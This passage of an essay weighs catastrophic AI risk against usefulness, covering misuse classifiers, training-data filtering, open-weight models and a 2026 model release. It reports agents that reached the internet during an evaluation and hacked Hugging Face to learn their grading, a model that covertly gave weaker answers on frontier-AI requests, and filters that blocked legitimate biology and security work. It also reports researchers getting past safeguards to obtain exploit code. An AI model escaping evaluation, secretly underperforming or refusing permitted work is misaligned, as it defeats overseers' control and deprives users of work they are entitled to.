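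Nordhaus also noticed that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect anyone's decisions, however large the expected loss. The value of a precaution depends on how much of the risk it removes. The economist Antony Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts this but shows that the infinity can return when precautions make the tail thinner without removing it. He found only one of the objections he examined robust, the one about welfare near zero consumption. He concludes that the real question is the ethical one of how a society should value a catastrophe.

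Weitzman answered that infinity "is a side show". A cap on the worst possible loss removes it, and he had used one in the original article, but the result then depends on the cap. He based his on the rate at which people trade money for a lower chance of death. With a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life and an η of 2, people who value civilisation at 1,000 times a year's consumption per person should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. If they value it at 100 times, which is roughly what studies find for a single life, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody knows which valuation to use, and the two results differ by half of all consumption.

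Nordhaus calls a middle position weak tail dominance, in which rare events affect the best policy a great deal, but the policy eventually settles as one considers rarer and rarer events. Under strong tail dominance, it keeps changing. In a weak case, a building code that allowed for the worst earthquake in 100 years might have to change for the worst in 1,000, and then hardly at all for the worst in 10,000. *High Impact, Low Probability*, a 2011 study that put fat-tailed distributions into a climate model, found roughly this pattern. Its estimates of welfare depended strongly on the tail, but other assumptions could still matter.

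Weak dominance is enough to cast doubt on the compatibility argument. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible global catastrophes, though he thought climate change more worrying. His point about unknown spread seems to apply to advanced AI at least as well, since there are no past cases from which to estimate how bad the worst would be. The theorem gives a reason to distrust any estimate of catastrophic risk extrapolated from everyday incidents. It does not supply a probability for the worst case or justify unlimited sacrifice to reduce the risk from AI.

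### When the first failure ends the series

Expected loss is a useful measure of risk for an insurer, because premiums from thousands of homeowners pay for the one house that burns down, but it is less useful when a single failure ends the activity.

A hypothetical society produces one unit of output a year for up to 100 years. In one version, each year has a 1% chance of an accident that destroys that year's output. The society can expect 99 units in total, and it has a better than 99% chance of getting at least 95. In the other version, the accident is equally likely and destroys the same output that year, but it also stops all production for good. Expected output falls to about 63 units, and the society has only a 37% chance of producing for all 100 years.

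The expected figure of 63 already includes the lost future, as long as that loss was counted. But the figure is an average over many societies, and good outcomes in other societies cannot make up for an accident in one's own. People also cannot learn to avoid the accident by going through it. Small yearly risks also accumulate. The developer in the first section whose filter and monitoring left a risk of 3 in 1,000 a year would face a 26% chance of catastrophe over a century if nothing changed.

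Irreversibility also weakens the case for waiting to see what happens. Weitzman cites calculations that if all carbon dioxide emissions stopped, about 70% of the excess in the air would remain after a century and 40% after a thousand years. By the time people learned they were heading for disaster, they could do little about it. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that the public has downloaded.

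The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later (Sunstein, 2006, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*). Suppose a new system has a 5% chance of proving dangerous, and everyone will know within a year whether it is. If the harm would then be permanent and cost 1,000 units, it is worth paying up to 50 now for a reliable way to shut the system down. If people could repair the damage for 100 units, the same option would be worth only 5.

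Precautions can cause irreversible losses too. Weitzman acknowledged that heavy spending on clean energy might later prove partly unnecessary, and nobody could get the money back. Delaying a drug can also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. These losses do not defeat the argument for precaution, but they mean that the size of a loss matters as well as its permanence.

### If tiny probabilities always win

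This reasoning becomes ridiculous when taken far enough. In *Pascal's mugging*, Nick Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in return. Pascal values every happy day equally, with no upper limit. Even if he gives the mugger only one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping the promise, the expected gain is 100 happy days, so by this reasoning he should hand over the wallet. Every number here is finite, so excluding infinite values does not solve the problem.

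*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* sets a version of Pascal's mugging in a pub, without the magic. The mugger wants a pint, and argues from plausible facts about humanity's long future that buying it has a minuscule chance of affecting how that future goes. An opponent of any technology could argue the same way. Suppose a hospital's new booking software has a one in a trillion chance of leading to extinction, and the future would otherwise hold a quadrillion lives. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, which is enough reason to forbid the software. But cancelling it might have a similar chance of leading to extinction, and nobody could say which chance is larger.

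Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of enormous value to a certain but modest good. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the debate gives the example of choosing where to donate £1,500. Spending it on mosquito nets would probably save a life. A fanatic would instead fund a project to simulate brains on computers, which is probably physically impossible but would be immensely valuable if it worked.

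Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that refusing to be a fanatic is worse than being one, partly because it means turning down attractive trades. Most people would accept a slightly lower chance of success, say 99.9% of what it was, to save a thousand times as many lives. After 10,000 such trades the chance of success is about one in 22,000, and further trades can make it as small as anyone likes. Someone who wants to avoid fanaticism has to refuse one of the trades, although each looks as good as the one before. The main objection to Wilkinson's position is Pascal's mugging. Another problem is practical, because no one can tell a probability of one in a quadrillion from one a thousand times smaller, and the fanatic's choice may depend on the difference.

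Weitzman objected to the simple rule of ignoring any probability below some threshold, as people routinely do when they cross the road, because such cutoffs are arbitrary and a small, imprecise probability is not the same as zero. A threshold also gives people a reason to divide a risk into pieces. Suppose regulators ignore risks below one in 1,000, and companies release 200 models that each carry an independent one in 2,000 risk of catastrophe. Every release falls below the threshold, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%. Applying the threshold to the whole industry would prevent this, but regulators would then have to decide which companies and how many years to count together.

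For AI, much depends on whether the probabilities are close to the mugger's. Estimates of 3% or 10% are far above any threshold below which people ignore risks in ordinary life, and a yearly risk of 3 in 1,000 is 300,000 times the asteroid's. A person who accepts even a tenth of these figures can take AI risk seriously without being a fanatic, though someone who thinks the true figure is one in a trillion can fairly accuse the other side of Pascal's mugging. Nordhaus's point about policy also matters, because a particular precaution, such as a small company delaying one product, may barely change a risk even when the risk is large.

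### A precautionary principle for catastrophes

Legislators often need a rule they can apply without settling such disputes. One candidate is the precautionary principle, which in its strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk and requires regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this as "literally paralyzing", because regulation and inaction create risks too. The strong principle would forbid releasing a new medical model, since it might harm patients, and also forbid withholding it, since patients might die without it.

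Sunstein (2006) nonetheless defends a narrower rule, the *Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, which calls for precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. His first reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. His second is that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. His third is that risk, where the probabilities are known, differs from uncertainty, where they are not. The second reason applies well to AI, because a government that slows the industry gives up investment this year to prevent something that may never happen.

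But both options may carry a risk of catastrophe. In a hypothetical case, delaying AI development would lower the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 in 1,000 but raise the chance of an equally deadly pandemic by 1 in 1,000, because the world would lack vaccines that AI might have designed. The principle supports precautions against both. To choose, a government has to compare the two probabilities, but the principle was supposed to help it decide without them. Sunstein's rule is still useful where only one option carries a catastrophic risk, which is roughly the case when deciding whether to add an inexpensive filter on questions about dangerous viruses.

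### What "limited" means

People who call the serious risks of AI limited may mean that catastrophe will seldom happen, or that the expected harm is modest. The second claim does not follow from the first. In the first section's table, adding a delay cut the yearly risk from 3 to 1 in 1,000 at a cost of 20 units of usefulness. That is a good bargain if the catastrophe would cost more than

20 ÷ 0.002 = 10,000 units

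or a hundred years of everything the model produces. An attack that cut off a city's electricity for a week might cost far less, and then the delay would be a waste. Human extinction would presumably cost far more, though how much more is a question for the growth models discussed later. In that case the catastrophe should decide the matter, even though 997 years in every 1,000 would pass without one.

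## Can dangerous uses be blocked without losing useful ones?

In the first section's hypothetical table, a filter on dangerous biology requests removed 40% of the risk and gave up 1 of 100 units of usefulness. Developers now run such filters on real traffic, and the resulting measurements can be used to test the second and third premises for misuse: that developers can separate the dangerous cases from the valuable ones, and that they lose little by doing so.

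### Dual use

Dangerous uses are hard to separate from useful ones because some knowledge and skills are dual-use, meaning they can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives two examples. Knowledge of viruses can help a researcher create a vaccine or an attacker design a pathogen, and knowledge of software flaws can help people fix them or exploit them.

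A filter typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above a threshold. The more the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, the more harmless requests the filter must block to stop the harmful ones. A question about making nerve gas looks nothing like one about an unpaid invoice, so a threshold can separate the two while blocking almost no harmless requests. But if harmful and harmless requests had the same distribution of scores, a threshold that blocked 95% of the harmful ones would also block 95% of the harmless ones.

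Technical work lies somewhere between. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), harmless and hazardous projects in the same field share vocabulary, notation and methods, and two requests may differ mainly in what the person ultimately wants to produce. Language models also represent such pairs in much the same way at first, and differences appear mostly in later stages of processing. The overlap is especially large in computer security. The cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, cited by the Washington think tank CEPA, observed that the first steps of attacking and defending a network "look exactly the same".

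### What a classifier costs

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of its own classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with a plain-language list of permitted topics, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. They had a language model write examples of both and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

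The prototype classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. With better training data and new thresholds, the team cut this to about 1.74% for the same range of weapons. On 5,000 random conversations, a version limited to chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points compared with the same model without classifiers, and it increased the computing needed to answer by 23.7%.

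That version blocked 95% of a large set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, the people who spent more than 3,000 hours trying to defeat the classifiers by hand tested the prototype. The best evidence that the method withstands attacks therefore comes from a different system than the best evidence that it preserves useful uses.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed that gap. Their system starts with a probe, a simple calculation on internal signals the guarded model already produces. The probe checks every exchange with almost no extra computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the question and answer together. For a month from December 1, 2025, they ran the system in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers spent about 1,700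 hours trying to defeat the same system and found one serious weakness.

The published cost figures are easy to misread, because they have different baselines:

| Reported figure | What it is measured against |
|---|---|
| 0.38 points more refusals (2025) | The same model without classifiers, chemical weapons only |
| 23.7% more computing (2025) | The cost of running the model alone |
| 0.05% of queries refused (2026) | All queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the month |
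| 3.5% relative computing cost (2026) | The added cost of the previous classifiers |
| About 1% more computing (2026) | The cost of running Claude Opus 4.0 alone |

The figure to compare with 23.7% is the 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, because the 3.5% is not a share of the model's own cost. That article also describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for the previous generation of classifiers, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

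Even so, the savings are large. If Anthropic had spent its whole $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on answering customers, an overhead of 23.7% would have cost about $2.1 billion, and an overhead of 1% about $90 million. The real sums are smaller because part of the bill pays for training. Within about a year, better technology reduced the filter's overhead from a commercially impractical level to one that most customers won't notice.

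### Rare dangers and false positives

Most customers will not notice, but a few will. A false positive is a harmless request that a filter wrongly flags as dangerous, and when real dangers are rare, even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless requests. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. Its filter catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, which comes to

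0.0005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 5,000

The filter blocks about 5,095 conversations in all, and 98% of them are harmless. That is 53 harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

The filter can still be worth running. If each wrongly blocked conversation costs the user and the company a total of $10, the filter's mistakes cost $50,000, or about $530 for each dangerous conversation it stops. Suppose one in 1,000 dangerous conversations would otherwise have led to $1 million of damage. Stopping one then prevents an expected loss of $1,000, which is more than the $530 it costs. If the damage could be an epidemic, the filter is worth running at a far higher cost.

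The tradeoff gets worse as the filter gets stricter. Suppose a lower threshold caught 99 dangerous conversations instead of 95 but doubled the false positives from 5,000 to 10,000. The filter would refuse 1,250 more harmless conversations for each additional dangerous one it stopped.

It also matters who receives the refusals. If all 5,000 fall in one technical field that accounts for 1% of traffic, that field loses 5% of its 100,000 conversations. The damage to the field's work could be greater than 5%. For example, if an automated research task needed 50 exchanges with the model, each with an independent 5% chance of a refusal, only about 8% of such tasks would finish without one. In practice refusals probably cluster, so that many projects proceed normally and a few become almost impossible.

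Sharma and colleagues found a milder form of this concentration. On 1,000 chemistry-related queries from real users, the model alone refused 3.6%, and their classifiers blocked another 3.4%. That is about nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of a set of school and college chemistry questions, but 26% of a set of graduate-level ones. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink. But in 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, which uses little compute, still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than full classifiers did. This is one reason to have a second classifier check the requests it flags.

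The third premise can therefore be true for the average customer but false for a toxicologist. These exceptions matter because some of the people who work most closely with dangerous knowledge develop vaccines, antidotes and detectors.

### Removing the knowledge in training

A classifier leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. The other main method is to remove dangerous material from the training text so that the model doesn't learn it.

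In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered versions of it. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by commercial standards. The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, passed without further checks. The strictest version discarded all the others, while gentler versions used a classifier to find and keep the harmless ones. Even the version that used the most computation added less than 1% to the amount needed for training.

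They then asked the models multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, on which guessing would score 25%. The unfiltered model averaged 39.7% and the strictly filtered one 29.9%, so the filter removed about two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. The average on four general tests fell by half a percentage point, to 55.5%. A version with a gentler filter in the last stage of training scored 57.9% on the general tests, better than the unfiltered model, and 30.4% on the weapons-related questions.

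These general tests could easily miss the most important loss, which is knowledge that medical researchers need. Three of the four measure common sense and reading comprehension. On the fourth, a broad exam in 57 subjects, the score fell from 44.9% to 43.2% under the strict filter. The list of blocked terms included "inactivated vaccine" and elvitegravir, a drug against HIV. A model could lose much of what a vaccine researcher needs and still complete everyday sentences well. O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests do not detect, and they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

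Anthropic's own experiment removed less. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) cut a model's score on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction, counting only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing, so two-thirds of that knowledge remained. They found no significant loss in the harmless abilities they tested. When they filtered too aggressively, the main damage was to ordinary chemistry and biology, the same fields where classifiers block harmless uses.

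Filtering training data more finely may preserve more useful abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words, instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while keeping biology. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model scored at roughly the level of guessing on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are much larger. However, medicine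 may be easier to separate from biology than weapons-related virology is from the virology needed for vaccines.

A model can also use information that was not in its training data. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, the models answered well, so a filtered model with a search engine may be able to find much of the information it lacks. The researchers reply that a person could use the same search engine, in which case the model adds little. But the model could still help if it understands the paper better than the person does. The researchers also suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language.

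Finally, filtering gives every customer the same model. A biosecurity laboratory that needs advanced virology would need a second model, and training a frontier model twice is extremely expensive. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tested a possible solution that stores each category of dual-use knowledge in its own module during training. The developer can then delete the virology module from the public's version and keep it in the laboratory's. With four modules, a single training run yields 16 versions. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering and did not reduce general performance. The tests measured only how well the models predict text, and Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model. Anthropic warns that some dual-use knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

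### Models that anyone can download

Classifiers work only while the developer controls the computer that runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. Users run the model on their own machines, so their requests never pass through the developer's classifiers. The developer cannot suspend their accounts or recall their copies. Users can also train the model further, and O'Brien and colleagues report that a modest amount of extra training is enough to undo most safeguards developers build into such models.

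Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood extra training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards in the comparison. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in. They filtered it out of the training data and trained the model against the subject as well. Restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Further training can still weaken the protection. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), extra training on viral genomes can improve some dual-use abilities of Evo 2, a genetics model whose developers had left those genomes out. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biology from the training data of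 an open-weight model it released in 2025, but nothing requires other developers to do the same.

This reduces the benefit of any one company's filter. Suppose the filter in the earlier example still blocks 95 dangerous conversations, but 80% of the people behind them turn to an open-weight model that serves them almost as well. The filter then prevents only 19 dangerous conversations. It still blocks 5,000 harmless ones, so the number of harmless conversations blocked for each dangerous one prevented rises from 53 to 263.

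How many people would switch depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best commercial ones. O'Brien and colleagues put the lag at six to twelve months in 2025. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) put it at only a few months by July 2026. On those figures, a filter on the best commercial model mostly delays the spread of a dangerous ability.

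A delay can be valuable if people use the time to improve their defenses. CyberScoop reports that Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said the United States and its allies are "buying time for our systems to become more secure". A few months is long enough to repair many software flaws, but a delay is much less useful against a new virus because the human immune system can't be updated like software.

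### The dispute over cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, blocking a request can make people less safe, because many of the people who ask how to break into a system are trying to protect it. In August 2026, more than 100 signatories warned in an open letter that hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon face attacks that use AI, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. People on all sides of the argument accept that the danger is real, but they disagree about whether restrictions on AI models reduce it.

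The conflict between blocking dangerous uses and keeping useful ones became public in June, when dozens of security leaders protested against the Trump administration's restrictions on Anthropic. They argued that the government might weaken the country's defences. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios for *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

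The critics' best example is a loss-of-control incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, hundreds of agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with leading Western commercial models, the models' safeguards against misuse blocked the work. CEPA reports that the company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers.

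Saxe makes the general case against restrictions. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before they release it. They also have more to gain, since a skilled and well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation without AI. Attackers are unlikely to rely on commercial models, where specialists monitor users and can block them, because they can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model instead. He would make the best commercial models widely available for security work, monitor for abuse and respond to it quickly.

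His argument depends on whether attackers or defenders can switch to another model more easily. Suppose a filter blocks 95 of 100 requests from attackers, each of which would have caused $1 million of damage. It also blocks 2,000 of 10,000 requests from defenders, each of which would have prevented $10,000 of damage. If nobody has an alternative, the filter prevents $95 million of damage and causes $20 million, so it is worth having. If 80% of the blocked attackers switch to an equally good open-weight model, the filter prevents only $19 million of damage while still causing $20 million, so it does slightly more harm than good. But if 80% of the blocked defenders switch as well, the damage it causes falls to $4 million and the filter is worth having again.

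Defenders can switch models, as Hugging Face did, at least when they have the staff and machines to run a large model themselves. A small hospital does not, and some public agencies might not allow a Chinese model on their networks. So Saxe is probably right that restrictions hold back many defenders, but his claim that defenders gain more than attackers from the best models is harder to establish. A defender has to find a flaw, repair it and get every user to install the repair, while an attacker needs only one machine whose owner has not installed it. His evidence is that AI has not transformed attackers' operations, even though it has been able to help with social engineering (tricking people into giving access) for a few years. That is weak evidence about models that can find and exploit software flaws on their own.

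The two fields also clash over how to control AI and who gets to say whether it is safe, according to Booth's *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan, who look for a middle position, write that AI safety researchers have largely treated the Hugging Face attack as a crisis of alignment, meaning a failure to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals. Rob T. Lee, a security practitioner, complains in *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026) that senators heard a briefing on AI's extreme dangers in September with nobody from cybersecurity, forensics or incident response in the room. Matthew Petti argues in the libertarian magazine Reason that banning uncontrolled research would leave AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly and deprive the public of the technology it needs to defend itself.

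As a compromise, developers can consider who is asking as well as what they ask. If attackers and defenders begin with the same request, a developer can learn more from a verified identity and a record of past work than from the wording. Removable modules would make such a policy easier to enforce, but the release of Claude Mythos, discussed in the next section, shows how a company can apply the policy without them. However, vetting can wrongly exclude legitimate users. A volunteer who maintains a program that thousands of companies depend on may need the best model as much as a bank's security team does, but has no employer to vouch for the work.

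## How Claude Mythos and Claude Fable were released in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but said it would not sell the model to the public. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company feared hackers would use it to break into computer networks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the first version, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that some security experts applauded the decision, while others wanted far more researchers to have the model, to learn what it could do and to use it for defence. A week later OpenAI gave a similar model to hundreds of organisations and promised it to thousands more.

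On June 9 Anthropic released a successor under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, a group it was then expanding by 150 organisations, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse. Comparing them is therefore an unusually direct test of whether a company can sell a dangerous model with its dangerous uses blocked, and what customers lose when it does.

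### What the safeguards blocked

Anthropic's launch post describes classifiers for three kinds of request: cyberattacks and the steps that lead up to them, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers and might then release it without safeguards. When a classifier flagged a request, such as a toxicologist's question, the user received a notice and an answer from an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than a refusal.

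This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared with the 0.05% of queries in the previous section, because a session can contain many queries and Fable's filters also covered most of biology, which the earlier filters were not designed to block.

Anthropic deliberately made the filters block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that someone who gets slightly past them reaches only harmless material. It made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

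Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad, as Anthropic acknowledged within days. The angriest complaints concerned a fourth restriction, on requests to help develop frontier AI models. Fable still answered these requests, but deliberately less well and without notifying the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to documentation quoted by Willison (2026), but the restriction also lost the company some trust among people it never affected. Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI added that Anthropic's own researchers worked without the restriction, which widened their advantage over independent researchers. Silicon Canals reports that the company conceded it had set the safeguards too strictly and promised to make the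 fourth restriction visible.

### The June directive

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government order that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, an extreme case of the separation problem described in the previous section.

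The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic's earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that applying the standard behind the order across the industry would essentially halt new releases. This is Anthropic's side of the dispute, and the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strong the government's case was.

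On June 26 the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The filters therefore now inconvenience ordinary programmers as well as biologists and security specialists.

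### Narrower filters

Over the summer Anthropic reduced false positives. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had launched Fable with almost all biology blocked because building a precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Precision is difficult because legitimate biology can involve toxins and pathogens. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and anyone who makes a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen. On August 7 the company introduced a classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. People could now ask Fable about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists and drug developers still could not use it for their research.

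Fable 5.1 followed in September. Customers could use it to look for software flaws but not to write attacks that exploit them. Programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

Tests of that version also show how much the remaining filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with a weaker model taking over whenever Fable's filters were triggered. The filters thus lowered the score by about a twelfth and removed about 60% of the new model's lead over Claude Opus 5, which scored 52.3%. Some of the gap may be due to chance, and the filters would have less effect for a customer whose work seldom involves security or biology.

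### What the selected defenders gained

The argument for restricted access is that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic says its partners used the models to secure critical software, but it did not say in the launch post how many flaws they had repaired or what attacks this might have prevented. Without this information, it is hard to tell whether the critics were right in April that 40 organisations were too few.

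The June order weakened defenders' head start because it cut off their access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else's. US organisations began to regain access after two weeks, but in September the successor, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to a set of US organisations. Foreign partners could still use Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover.

Vetting was also slow. Anthropic had said in June that some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks, but it had enrolled only the first participants when it released version 5.1. For security work, it partly avoided the need for vetting by putting Mythos 5.1 in a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. This lets a small company use the model to find flaws in its code without being able to direct it at someone else's network.

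### Costs of the safeguards and costs of the order

Anthropic's own precautions caused the two-month wait between April and June, the weaker answers in flagged sessions and the exclusion of professional biologists. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse, a policy it said "carries real costs for us with customers". It waived the policy for eligible customers in September.

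The government's order kept the public from using Fable at all for 18 days, from June 13 to June 30. The government and Anthropic are each partly responsible for the extra false positives in coding, because Anthropic built the new classifier in response to the report that prompted the order.

Anthropic did not put a dollar figure on any of this in its posts about Fable, but a rough calculation gives a sense of proportion. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $90 million a day. Suppose that Fable would have brought in a fifth of that, and that half of the money went to other Claude models during the suspension. The order then cost

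18 × $90 million × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ $160 million

or about 1% of the half-year's revenue. Now suppose that the filters affected 5% of Fable's sales, and that Anthropic earned half as much on those because Opus 4.8 sells at half the price. That comes to about $450,000 a day, and the filters would need roughly a year to cost as much as the suspension did in 18 days. The comparison leaves out customers who went elsewhere because of the filters, who could easily matter more than the lower price.

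Investors worried that the government might issue another such order. In a copy of the prospectus that Reuters saw in early October, Anthropic warned that similar orders could bring "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The forecasting firm FutureSearch estimated in June that the suspension had cut the chance of a stock market listing by May 21, 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The order may still have affected the offering price.

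Some losses from the same period have other causes. The "material revenue losses" in Anthropic's prospectus came from an earlier dispute, in which the president told federal agencies in February to stop using its models. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers. Anthropic also planned to drop Fable from its subscriptions after two weeks because the company was short of computing power. Willison (2026) argues in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made that plan untenable. In July, Anthropic made Fable a permanent part of its more expensive subscriptions. The shortage of computing power probably also reduced the cost of the spring delay, because chips that were not running Mythos for the public could serve customers of other models.

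The two main causes overlap. The government was worried about the same rare uses as Anthropic, which had spent months warning publicly about their dangers. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, calls the result a crisis of the company's own making. That seems too harsh if the weakness was as minor as Anthropic says. But a company that sells a model it has described as a hacker's tool should probably expect governments to react strongly when somebody gets past the filters, and should count that reaction among the costs of the dangerous uses.

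### Support for both sides

For defenders of the compatibility argument, the main fact is how quickly a public release followed. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for the public in April, then in June publicly released Fable, a model of the same class, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. In more than 95% of sessions, Fable performed essentially as well as the unfiltered model. Osmani, a developer, calls the friction from the filters "a solvable early-days problem" in *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, and the filters did become more precise within months. Even Mowshowitz, who considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice.

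The opposing case is that the other 5% of sessions may hold a large share of the value, because benefits can be concentrated in rare cases just as harms can. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine, yet it sold Fable to everyone else by closing it to professionals in those fields. Its own protein designers found that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 sessions are worth $10 each and the other ten, all in drug research, are worth $1,000 each. A filter that affects only those ten affects 1% of sessions but about half of the total value. If the weaker model delivers 80% of what the better one would have, the loss is $2,000, or about 10% of the total value.

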